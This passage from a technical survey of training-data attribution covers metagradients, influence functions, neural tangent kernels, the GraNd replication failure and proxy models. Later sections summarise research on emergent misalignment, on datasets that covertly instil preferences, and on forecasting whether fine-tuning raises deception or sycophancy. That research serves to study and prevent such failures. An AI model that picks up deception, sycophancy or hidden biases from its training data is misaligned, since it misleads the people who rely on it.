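At each step, the score of every example in the batch is ηₜ aₜ₊₁ · g. The calculation carries only one vector, a, however many examples the run used. In the one-weight case with curvature 3, a starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.35, then 0.245. The example's score is 0.1 × 0.245 × 2 = 0.049, as before. An example with the same gradient used one step later would score 0.1 × 0.35 × 2 = 0.07, because its effect has had one less step to fade.

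The calculation requires only the product of the Hessian and a vector, not the full Hessian, which would have about 15 quadrillion entries for a model with 124 million weights. Automatic differentiation, the standard technique for computing gradients in software, can produce this product with a small multiple of the computation required for a gradient.

This is a special case of computing a metagradient. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes each training step as a function that takes the current state and returns the next one. The state includes the model's weights and anything else the optimizer stores. The chain rule then gives the metagradient, which is the derivative of the final measurement with respect to any continuous setting, such as a learning rate or the weight given to an example. The program works from the last step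 to the first, computing how the measurement depends on the state at each step and adding up the setting's contributions.

The calculation needs the states in reverse order, which makes storage difficult. For the small GPT-2 run described earlier, each state under AdamW has three numbers per weight, or about 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing all 9,536 states would take about 14 terabytes.

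Engstrom and colleagues introduce REPLAY, an algorithm that keeps a few training states and recomputes the others as needed. This works only if the run is exactly repeatable. REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment into k smaller segments, and keeps subdividing the last one until k consecutive states fit in memory. After differentiating through those states, it deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch.

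For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores a number of states proportional to k log_k(T) and does the equivalent of 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With k = 22, the GPT-2 run would need roughly 66 stored states, or 100 gigabytes, and about four times the training steps of a single run, in addition to the differentiation.

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, is REPLAY with the example weights as the setting. Its prediction for a corpus w is

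f̂(w) = f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1)

where 1 is the list of weights in which every example counts fully. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

The computation given earlier, three to five times that of training, is for each measured output, but an output can be an average. A developer who wants to know how every document affects the mean loss on a large held-out set needs only one replay, because the mean is a single number.

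MAGIC scores examples that were in the training run, but some candidates may not have been. Engstrom and colleagues therefore add a loss term for every example in the candidate pool at one chosen step, and give each term a weight of zero. This leaves the run unchanged, but the derivative with respect to each weight estimates the effect of adding a tiny amount of that candidate at that step. They use the signs of these derivatives to add or remove copies of examples, then train again and repeat.

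In a contest for selecting image-and-caption data, this procedure beat the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten unfiltered data. This result compares whole datasets after several rounds of selection, so it does not test any one candidate's score.

Metagradients are also useful only if training is smooth in the example weights. Often it is not, and the calculation can then return infinite values. Engstrom and colleagues test for smoothness by training three times, first with a setting at its original value, then after one small shift, and then after a second small shift in the same direction. They check whether the model's weights respond similarly to both shifts. In an image classifier, wider layers, normalisation before each nonlinear operation and a smaller scale for the final output all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy.

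Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The examples used in those steps then get no score. Either remedy can also make the reference run differ from the run the developer plans to do.

### Many outputs from a few replays

A developer may want separate forecasts for hundreds of outputs, such as individual test questions. The scores then form a table with one row per output and one column per training example. MAGIC computes one row per replay.

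Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the fact that differentiation is linear. If the backward pass starts from a weighted sum of several outputs' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their rows. They measure a limited number of these combinations, then approximate each row with the closest mixture of the measured combinations.

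Finding the closest mixture requires the unknown row's dot product with each measured combination. Chen and colleagues compute these dot products without knowing the row. They treat each combination as a small change in the example weights and carry it forward through training, which gives a change in the final model's weights. The dot product of that change with an output's gradient equals the dot product of that output's row with the combination, so one forward pass per combination is enough for all the outputs.

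They offer two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the table as a whole, so outputs with large scores have the most influence. SPELL rescales the rows so that each output counts about equally. This suits the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and observed outcomes of models retrained on different subsets of the data.

They tested both on a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of short stories, with 500 outputs and 1 per cent of the examples removed. SPELL reached an average LDS of 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.55 with 100, against 0.995 for the full 500. With 100 replays, random combinations scored 0.45, and measuring 100 of the outputs individually scored 0.41. Keeping a little over half the score with a fifth of the replays may be enough for exploring a model's behaviour, but it loses most of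 the accuracy that justified the computation needed for exact derivatives.

### Approximating the later steps

Another way to save work is to compute everything in the unrolled formula except the final held-out gradient. What remains is a vector for each training example, which Wang and colleagues call its data value embedding:

e(z*) = η_{t*} [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t*+1}H_{t*+1})] g

Once these vectors exist, scoring all the examples against a new held-out text takes one gradient and a set of dot products, so researchers don't have to choose the text in advance.

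To compute the vectors, they replace each Hessian with a sum, over the batch, of each example's gradient multiplied by itself as a matrix. They call this the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation. The embedding then becomes

e(z*) = η_{t*}g* − η_{t*} Σ (g_z · g*) e(z)

where g* is the gradient of z* and the sum runs over every example z in every later batch. Each later example with a similar gradient subtracts some of its own embedding, in proportion to the similarity. This is the mathematics behind their example of the early text on quantum computing, whose effect shrinks when many similar texts follow.

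A sum of this kind cannot have negative curvature in any direction, so the approximation can make an effect grow only by overshooting. It therefore cannot reproduce the growth from 0.100 to 0.169 in the one-weight example.

A full-length embedding would be as large as the model, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve dot products, and treat the model's layers as independent. The stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes for Pythia-410M, an open language model, trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, a large text corpus.

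The estimated effects in that run, divided by the learning rate, were very high briefly at the start, then low, then rose steadily towards the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to gradients that were large at first and then shrank quickly, so later training erased less of the first examples' effects. The later rise occurs because a late example has fewer steps after it to erase its effect. The estimates come from a formula for SGD, which the researchers used as a stand-in for Adam, and measuring the effects by retraining the model might give a different curve.

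SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids tracking individual steps. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate stay constant within each. Passing through a segment of K steps then multiplies a displacement by approximately exp(−ηKH), with η and H now denoting the segment's averages. For an example used within the segment, the displacement at the segment's end is approximately

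(1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

where N is the number of training examples and g is now the example's own average gradient, not divided by the batch size. The experiments used six checkpoints and three segments. Because SOURCE averages over the random choice of batches, it estimates something closer to an average effect than a trajectory-specific one, though the starting weights stay fixed unless somebody repeats the calculation with other seeds.

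The classical influence function is what remains when training has converged. Suppose that the weights minimise the average training loss, that the minimum is unique and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Removing one example moves the minimum by about (1/N)H⁻¹g, so the held-out loss changes by about

(1/N) ∇L(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

The unrolled formula gives the same result. If training uses an example repeatedly, the effect of each use fades over later steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 3, each step multiplies the earlier effects by 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, so the remaining effects add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …) = 1/3, which is one divided by the curvature. In many dimensions, the same sum gives H⁻¹.

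Pre-training stops well before this limit. For example, suppose a segment has 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and a flat direction has curvature 0.01. The influence function multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1/0.01 = 100, while SOURCE multiplies it by (1 − exp(−0.1))/0.01, or about 9.5. The influence function's multiplier is larger because it includes progress that the run did not have time to make.

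Researchers usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature before inverting it. The SOURCE derivation gives 1/(ηK) for this constant, which is 0.1 here and reduces the multiplier to 9.1. Even with damping, an influence function computed at the final weights gives two identical documents the same score regardless of when they appeared in training.

Ilyas and Engstrom use "influence function" for the exact derivative of the trained model's output with respect to the example weights, whether or not training converged. In much of the earlier literature, the term refers to the formula with the inverse Hessian.

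### Carrying the change through AdamW

The factors (I − ηₜHₜ) belong to SGD. Deng and colleagues write the AdamW update as

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + c)

Here m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, also called the first and second moment estimates. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, λ sets how quickly the weights shrink, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All the operations on m and v apply to each weight separately. (The version printed in the MAGIC preprint appears to swap the two averages in the fraction, so it is safer to take the rule from here.)

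At the first AdamW update, both averages depend only on the current gradient, so m̂ = g₀ and v̂ = g₀², and the fraction is +1 or −1 apart from the tiny constant. Suppose one weight has a batch gradient of 4, of which a single example supplies 2. Removing the example halves the gradient but leaves the update unchanged, whereas the SGD formula with a learning rate of 0.1 would predict a displacement of 0.2. The example still affects the weight under AdamW, but only in later updates, through the averages.

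Deng and colleagues therefore change the example's gradient at its own step and track three quantities from then on: the changes in the weights, in m and in v. Writing a dot over a symbol for its rate of change with ε, the starting values at step t* are

ṁ = −(1 − β₁)g and v̇ = −2(1 − β₂) g_{t*} ⊙ g

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and g_{t*} is the full batch gradient. At every later step, the displaced weights change the batch gradient by Hₜθ̇ₜ, and this feeds into both averages:

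ṁₜ = β₁ṁₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Hₜθ̇ₜ

v̇ₜ = β₂v̇ₜ₋₁ + 2(1 − β₂) gₜ ⊙ (Hₜθ̇ₜ)

The change in the weights then follows from differentiating the update rule:

θ̇ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θ̇ₜ − ηₜ(Dₜ m̂̇ₜ − Sₜ v̂̇ₜ)

For each weight, D is 1/(√v̂ + c), and S is m̂ / [2√v̂ (√v̂ + c)²]. The term with D accounts for the change in the average gradient, and the term with S accounts for the change in the divisor. A single matrix can still map all three quantities from one step to the next, so the backward calculation works as before, with a state three times as long. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero, removing the shrinkage, and replacing the divisor with 1 recovers the SGD formula.

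An example can affect the second average, v, for a long time. With β₂ = 0.999, a common setting, 37 per cent of the initial change in v remains after 1,000 steps, not counting what later gradients add to that change.

The square root also causes numerical problems, because its slope approaches infinity as v approaches zero. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC to a model with 86 million weights, obtained non-finite scores until it added a small constant inside the root.

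Deriving the estimate for AdamW instead of SGD takes about three times the computation and working memory. It also rules out random projections, because they mix the weights and AdamW treats each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random selection of weights and average the scores over several selections. The extra computation and memory seem well worth it, since the change nearly doubled the scores' agreement with retraining in their GPT-2 experiments. MAGIC needs no separate derivation, because REPLAY differentiates whatever update the run used.

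### What the reference run must supply

| Method | Needed from a run | Treatment of later steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | Gradients at saved checkpoints | Left out |
| Classical influence function | Final weights and the curvature there | Assumes that training converged |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | Average curvature in each segment |
| Data value embeddings | Every example's gradient at the step that used it, and the final weights | Approximate curvature at each step, for SGD |
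| AdamW version of the embeddings | The same, with both moment estimates at every step | Approximate curvature at each step, for AdamW |
| MAGIC | Every optimizer state, saved or recomputed | Exact derivative |

Every method in the table requires a training run that has already happened, at least partly, so a forecast has to use a reference run. More faithful differentiation describes the reference run more accurately, but it doesn't show that the target run will respond the same way.

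Even within the reference run, an exact derivative does not exactly predict the effect of removing an example. In the one-weight example with curvature 3, suppose that the held-out loss also has a curvature of 3. Removing the example shifts the final weight by 0.1 × 2 × 0.49 = 0.098. The rise in loss estimated from the derivative is 0.5 × 0.098 = 0.049, but the true rise is 0.049 + ½ × 3 × 0.098², or about 0.063. MAGIC would correctly return 0.049, the slope at full weight, but this is more than a fifth too low as an estimate of the removal effect.

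## Scoring examples from the starting weights alone

Once a developer has chosen an architecture and a seed, they can compute the gradients of the untrained model. Scoring documents with that model alone is the strictest form of the task because it uses no observations of training. For extremely wide networks, there is a theory for calculating the finished model's predictions from only the starting weights and the data.

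### When the starting weights fix the outcome

Let u(x) be a network's output on an input x, treated as a single number for simplicity, and let u₀(x) be its output at the starting weights θ₀. If training moves the weights only slightly, the output is nearly linear in the movement:

u(x) ≈ u₀(x) + ∇u₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that this approximation becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, if the learning rate is below a threshold. A very wide network can fit its data while each weight hardly moves, so the gradients ∇u₀ barely change during training.

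The influence of one input on another then depends on the dot product of their gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇u₀(x) · ∇u₀(x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced. (A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are.) If the network trains to convergence on a squared-error loss, its output on x is

u(x) = u₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [y − u₀(X)]

Here X is the list of training inputs and y is the list of their targets. Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and every training input, and Θ(X, X) is the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs. If training stops early, at time t, the bracket is first multiplied by I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X)).

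Everything on the right-hand side exists before training. To find the effect of leaving out an example, the developer deletes its row and column from the table and recalculates.

For example, suppose that all outputs start at zero and that examples A and B both have a target of 1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. A test input has a kernel value of 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B. After training on both, the output on the test input is 0.8. Removing A would lower it to 0.4, but removing B would leave it at 0.8. B accounts for a third of the change in this output in the first training step, so a one-step score would give B half as much credit as A. The full formula correctly gives B no credit, because training on A alone produces the same output.

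At infinite width, the kernel is also the same for every seed. Only the initial outputs differ, and they average to zero, so the mean prediction over seeds depends only on the kernel and the targets. A developer could therefore calculate a document's average effect on the predictions without training a model. Lee and colleagues also found that real networks of practical widths agreed well with their linear approximations, including a wide residual network for classifying images.

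The calculation would be impractical for a language model even if the theory held. With one output per row, the table for the small GPT-2 run would have about 6 trillion entries and fill 24 terabytes, and inverting it would take more computation than the training run. The full table would be far larger, because GPT-2 has 50,257 outputs for every token.

### Why real networks depart from the theory

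The theory assumes plain SGD, a tiny learning rate and training to convergence, among other conditions listed in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025). Pre-training usually meets none of these three. The deeper problem is that a network's features, the quantities its inner layers compute from an input, change during training. In the theory, they stay almost exactly as they were at random initialisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a fixed-feature theory and contrasts it with networks whose hidden features change substantially. With a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network affects the result, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

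Pre-training is largely meant to learn features. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proved that the standard ways of scaling a network's weights have no infinite-width limit that learns features. It illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Networks that learned features separated the names of American cities from those of states, while the kernel limit left the words in essentially random positions.

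*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes part of this. It reports that features can change even when the weights barely move, if the network has at least two hidden layers and uses ReLU, a common non-linear operation. That dispute is about which idealised networks learn features. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used image classifiers to test whether the starting kernel describes an ordinary network.

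Researchers trained a small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and switched from normal training to its linear approximation at various points. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of using the approximation from the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as normal training throughout. Even at a very low learning rate, normal training beat the linear approximation at the starting weights during the first few epochs.

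These numbers don't apply directly to language models, which usually see most of their data once. But they suggest that a kernel becomes informative only after some training, and getting a partly trained model requires a reference run. A score from step 0 also gives each document one fixed value, but *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found across several seeds that the contributions of different kinds of data change over pre-training.

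The random seed used to set a language model's starting weights also affects its predictions before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that untrained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, have certain tokens as their top prediction far more often than others, and that the seed alone determines which ones. Enough of this bias remained after training to identify the seed. An example's gradient depends on the gap between the predicted and actual tokens, so its score at the start probably depends partly on whether its text contains the favoured tokens. Averaging scores over seeds would remove this noise but would not add any knowledge of language.

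### Valuing data with the starting kernel

Some researchers have used the kernel for a more modest purpose, ranking data instead of predicting the finished model exactly. Wu, Shu and Low (2022), in *DAVINZ*, score a whole dataset S against a validation set T:

score = −κ √(ŷᵀΘ⁻¹ŷ / m) − d(T, S)

The first term measures how hard the dataset is to fit. ŷ contains the gaps between the targets and the untrained network's outputs, Θ is the kernel table at the starting weights, and m is the number of examples. The second term, d, is a statistical distance between the training and validation inputs, and κ balances the two terms. The formula comes from an upper bound on the trained network's error, so a higher score should mean a better dataset.

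Across 200 datasets of up to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the score had a correlation of 0.954 with the accuracy of trained networks. More data usually raises both, so dataset size may account for much of the correlation.

A harder test involved ten contributors, each of whom supplied images from only one class. The researchers left out one contributor at a time and compared the change in DAVINZ's score with the change in accuracy. The correlation was about 0.85 for MNIST but only 0.46 and 0.55 for two networks on CIFAR-10. Training those two networks for 300 epochs gave correlations of 0.53 and 0.63 but took over 30 times as long. DAVINZ was therefore a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and computing time in this setting. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

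It is less clear how much of its success comes from the starting weights. In another test, the validation set contained digits on varied backgrounds, and the training sets mixed these with plain digits in different proportions. The kernel term alone produced a ranking of the training sets that didn't match their true value. Adding the distance term raised the correlation to 0.960, but that term only compares inputs and doesn't use the network.

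These results are for whole datasets. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (Ki, Choi and Chung, 2023) scores individual examples using the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network, which can be computed from the inputs with an exact formula. The paper defines a dataset's complexity as yᵀH⁻¹y, where H is the matrix of kernel values between examples and y is the vector of labels. An example's complexity-gap score is how much removing it lowers the complexity.

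An example's score is high when it resembles others that have a different label. With the kernel values from earlier, A and B together have a complexity of 1.33 if both have the label 1. A alone has a complexity of 1, so B's score is 0.33. If B's label is −1 instead, the pair's complexity is 4 and B's score is 3.

Removing the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of CIFAR-10, or the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of CIFAR-100, reduced test accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The score was very good at finding wrong labels in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but less good at finding them in CIFAR-100.

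Ki and colleagues' score doesn't show whether an example helps or hurts the model. Mislabelled images score highly, and so do unusual but useful ones. In theory, removing a high-scoring example should lower the bound on the model's error, but in the experiments on clean data, removing high-scoring examples first made accuracy fall fastest. The score is therefore better understood as measuring how unusual an example is. The theory behind it also covers only two-layer networks, and Ki and colleagues leave deeper ones as an open problem.

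### The GraNd score and its failed replication

The best-known claim for scoring examples at initialisation was a mistake. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed the GraNd score, which is the length of an example's loss gradient, averaged over models trained from different seeds:

GraNd(x) = E ‖g(x)‖

The score builds on the one-step estimate for SGD, which is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so an example with a short gradient has a small immediate effect on other examples. An example with a long gradient may have a large effect or almost none, and the length doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad.

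The original paper reported that GraNd worked even before training. In every setting tested, keeping the examples with the highest initial scores gave significantly better accuracy than keeping a random subset, and sometimes nearly matched training on all the data. Reviewers had been sceptical, but Paul and colleagues concluded that a random network's response to the data contained surprisingly rich information about the classification problem.

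*Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) starts from the suspicion that the initial score simply tracks the size of the input. For a linear classifier, the gradient's length is the error's length times the input's length, where the input's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the error's length is about 0.95 for every image, and the gradient's length differs between images only because the input's length does.

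Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between the two measures on CIFAR-10 in three separate implementations. Kirsch tested pruning in two of them, and neither measure beat random selection in either one. In one of the two, the initial GraNd score did worse than random selection.

The original result came from a bug in Flax, a software library that Paul and colleagues used to load saved models. When a program requested the checkpoint at step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the supposedly untrained models had already been trained. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They have since published a corrected version, in which they report that scores from the starting weights do not perform well.

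In Kirsch's replication, GraNd did rank examples usefully when computed slightly later in training, at epoch 20 of 200. So did EL2N, a similar score based on the length of the classifier's error vector. Using EL2N scores from a few epochs into training, Paul and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. The bug had led to an accidental comparison of the same score on trained and untrained weights, and only the trained weights produced the good result.

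These results are all for image classifiers, and the claim about initialisation is now mainly of historical interest. But part of Kirsch's argument should still apply to language models. Before training, a language model's loss is close to that of uniform guessing on almost any text, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to how much it could learn from a document.

When 30 per cent or less of the data is kept, random selection outperforms most methods that rank examples by a score, including GraNd. Ayed and Hayou (2023) explain in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that keeping only the top-scoring examples changes the distribution of the data, so the model learns a different task from the intended one. Selecting by score could therefore produce a poor corpus even if the score is accurate for each example.

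### Starting from a trained model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Because the starting weights already contain useful features, a linear approximation is more plausible. *Estimating informativeness of samples with smooth unique information* uses such an approximation to score individual examples and reports that it is accurate for pre-trained image classifiers.

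In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (July 2026) tried a forecast from the frozen weights of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The study concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave much more broadly. One dataset contained insecure code, and another presented the same code as teaching material.

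For each test prompt, Nadaf measured misalignment as the difference between the log-probabilities of one misaligned answer and one aligned answer. The forecast was the dot product of this measure's gradient with the direction of the first Adam update on the dataset, both computed before any training. Across groups of prompts, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured up to 375 steps into fine-tuning.

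That result is impressive, but it mostly reflects which prompts are easy to move, whatever the dataset. Across prompts, the forecasts for the two versions of the code had a correlation of 0.99. Insecure code did have a slightly stronger predicted effect than the educational version, by about 7 per cent of the effect they shared. However, ordinary chat data had a stronger predicted effect than insecure code, and a scrambled version of the insecure code had a stronger one still. When a judge model rated the fine-tuned models' free answers, the models trained on the educational version were misaligned at least as often as those trained on insecure code. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which one will move the model further, and the high correlation doesn't show this. The study also didn't forecast the effects of individual training examples.

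### Forecasting behaviour from the fine-tuning data

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) forecast a dataset's effect without computing any gradients. They ran each training example through the model and recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers an inner layer produces) at the last token. They averaged these hidden states over the dataset, multiplied the average by a chosen strength, and added the result to the model's hidden states while it answered test questions. They used the change in its answers to predict what fine-tuning on the dataset would do.

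They tested this on datasets that gave a model particular preferences without openly mentioning them. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named the preferred item were:

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

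Two of the forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the effect, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, so it isn't clear how a developer who didn't already know the effect should choose a strength. The method took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. It could predict the direction of the Reagan effect from as few as four examples, partly because every example in the dataset carried the same bias. The researchers left mixed datasets and forecasts for single examples to future work.

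Another approach is to have a language model read the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. In their best method, a language model rates how consistently and broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines those ratings with how often the failure occurred in earlier fine-tuning runs and how prone the target model already is to it.

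On stronger models and datasets that had been held out, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.801, meaning it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't about 80 per cent of the time. Chance is 0.5, and the best directly prompted language model scored 0.653.

Those forecasts are for whole datasets. The researchers also used the ratings to help a classifier find individual rows that cause misalignment, and it found some that other filters had missed. Removing flagged rows from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, usually reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of longer conversations showed little benefit. Both tests measured the combined effect of removing many rows, so they do not validate a forecast for any single row.

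Nadaf's forecast and the one based on hidden states both depend on features that the model learned in pre-training, so their success with a trained model gives little reason to expect them to work with random weights. An untrained model's average hidden state over texts about pandas reflects only which tokens the texts contain and how the random weights combine them. Adding this average to the model's activations cannot reveal a future preference, because the model cannot yet answer questions about animals.

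This objection doesn't apply to using a trained language model to read the data, because that model already has knowledge of its own. But the evidence for this method still comes from fine-tuning, mostly with datasets of about a thousand rows, some of them written to cause the failures in question. In pre-training, a single document is a tiny part of a mixed corpus, and the model being trained hasn't yet learned most of what would determine the document's effect.

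## Using a smaller model's training run as a stand-in

Untrained weights contain almost nothing about language, so developers who want to forecast the value of data usually first train a small proxy model on a sample of the candidate data. They assume that data will affect the target model in much the same way as it affects the proxy. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a run with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the tokens takes about a hundredth of the compute.

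A developer can train a proxy separately on each candidate dataset and compare the finished models. This is impractical for single documents, because measuring one document's average effect takes thousands of runs even for a model with 124 million weights. To score single documents, a developer therefore trains the proxy once and applies a first-order method to its gradients. The forecast can be wrong because the score is an inaccurate estimate of the document's effect on the proxy, or because the effect on the proxy differs from the effect on the target.

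### What has to carry over

Only the ranking of documents needs to carry over from the smaller model to the larger one when the goal is to fill a fixed token budget with the best available documents. The sign of a document's effect must carry over when deciding whether the document does harm, and the absolute size of the effect must carry over when paying its owner in proportion to its contribution.

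Suppose three documents lower the loss by 3, 1 and −1 units in the proxy and by 10, 6 and 2 units in the target. The proxy ranks the documents correctly, but it gets the size of every effect wrong, and the third document raises the proxy's loss while lowering the target's. The correlation between the two sets of effects is still exactly 1, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. Nearly all the evidence on proxies consists of correlations, so it is evidence about how well they rank documents, not about whether they predict the sign or size of an effect.

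The absolute size of a document's effect is the least likely to carry over from the smaller model to the larger one. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 125 million weights trains on 2.5 billion tokens and one with a billion weights trains on 20 billion, so the same document is eight times as large a share of the smaller model's training data. A developer could correct for this if every document's effect shrank by the same factor, but the factor may differ between documents.

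### Whole datasets, large and small models

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six were natural sources, such as Wikipedia, books or arXiv papers, and selection algorithms produced the other four. The largest models had 760 million weights, and every model trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight. For each of six test sets, they checked how well the small models' losses predicted the large models' losses across the ten datasets. They measured this with R², which is 1 when a plot of the large models' losses against the small models' losses is exactly a straight line.

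| Test set | R² with 175 times less compute | R² with 370 times less compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.97 | weaker |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The factors of 175 and 370 refer to training compute. The proxies had about 57 and 37 million weights, so they were only 13 and 20 times smaller than the large models. Results for the smaller proxies were mixed, with almost perfect agreement on three test sets, although Khaddaj and colleagues describe them as tending to predict poorly. The larger proxies already did relatively poorly on SQuAD. The choice of test set seems to matter at least as much as the gap in size.

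A proxy can be informative about a task even if it performs poorly on it. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, some proxies did no better than random guessing, yet their losses tracked those of the large models. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before while still rating a wrong one more likely, so its loss can improve before its accuracy does.

These ten datasets differ greatly, which makes agreement easier. A model that trains only on Markdown files will predict web text badly whatever its size. Developers more often compare two versions of the same web crawl, which differ much less.

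### Why selection can work when single scores disagree

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested proxies for attribution, but only in image classification. They used TRAK, which treats a trained model as linear near its final weights, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, and applies a known formula for leaving one point out of a logistic regression. On ImageNet, the largest network's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from networks 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller. The proxies lost little accuracy, but even the largest network's 0.21 is low, and each LDS test changes many training images at once.

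They tested dataset selection for language models by scoring a pool of 80 million sequences with proxy models of 125, 350 and 760 million weights, then training a 760-million-weight model on the best 9 per cent or so. The selected data clearly beat random data on LAMBADA and SQuAD at every proxy size. The gain began to shrink once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's.

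The scores behind these selections barely agreed with each other. These are the rank correlations between the scores that different models gave the same training sequences:

| Pair of models (millions of weights) | Scores for LAMBADA | Scores for SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 and 350 | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| 350 and 760 | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 125 and 760 | 0.16 | 0.054 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.16 means that the two models put a random pair of sequences in the same order about 55 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.054 means they do so about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

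Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each set of scores came from only three models, trained on different random subsets. The paper doesn't compare two independent sets of scores from models of the same size, which would help show how much is noise. The true effects may agree better than the scores do, but a developer can't observe the true effects and has to rely on the scores.

Such weak scores can still produce a good dataset because the errors on individual sequences average out. If the large model's scores are correct and the proxy's have a rank correlation of 0.16 with them, the top 9 per cent by proxy score would be, on average, about 0.3 standard deviations better than the pool. Each selected sequence would have only about a 62 per cent chance of being better than average. But the selection contains 7.5 million sequences, so the random error in its average would be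 about 0.0004 standard deviations, and the group would be practically certain to be better than the pool.

The same thing happens when a developer compares whole datasets, because errors that are independent from one document to the next cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that many documents share. For example, if a small model can't yet learn anything from advanced mathematics, a developer who relies on it will undervalue every document on the subject.

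Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that scoring all 80 million sequences with a single 125-million-weight model takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about six times as many as training the 760-million-weight model once. Scoring therefore makes sense only if the target model is much larger, or if the developer scores a sample and trains a scorer that uses less computation to predict the remaining scores.

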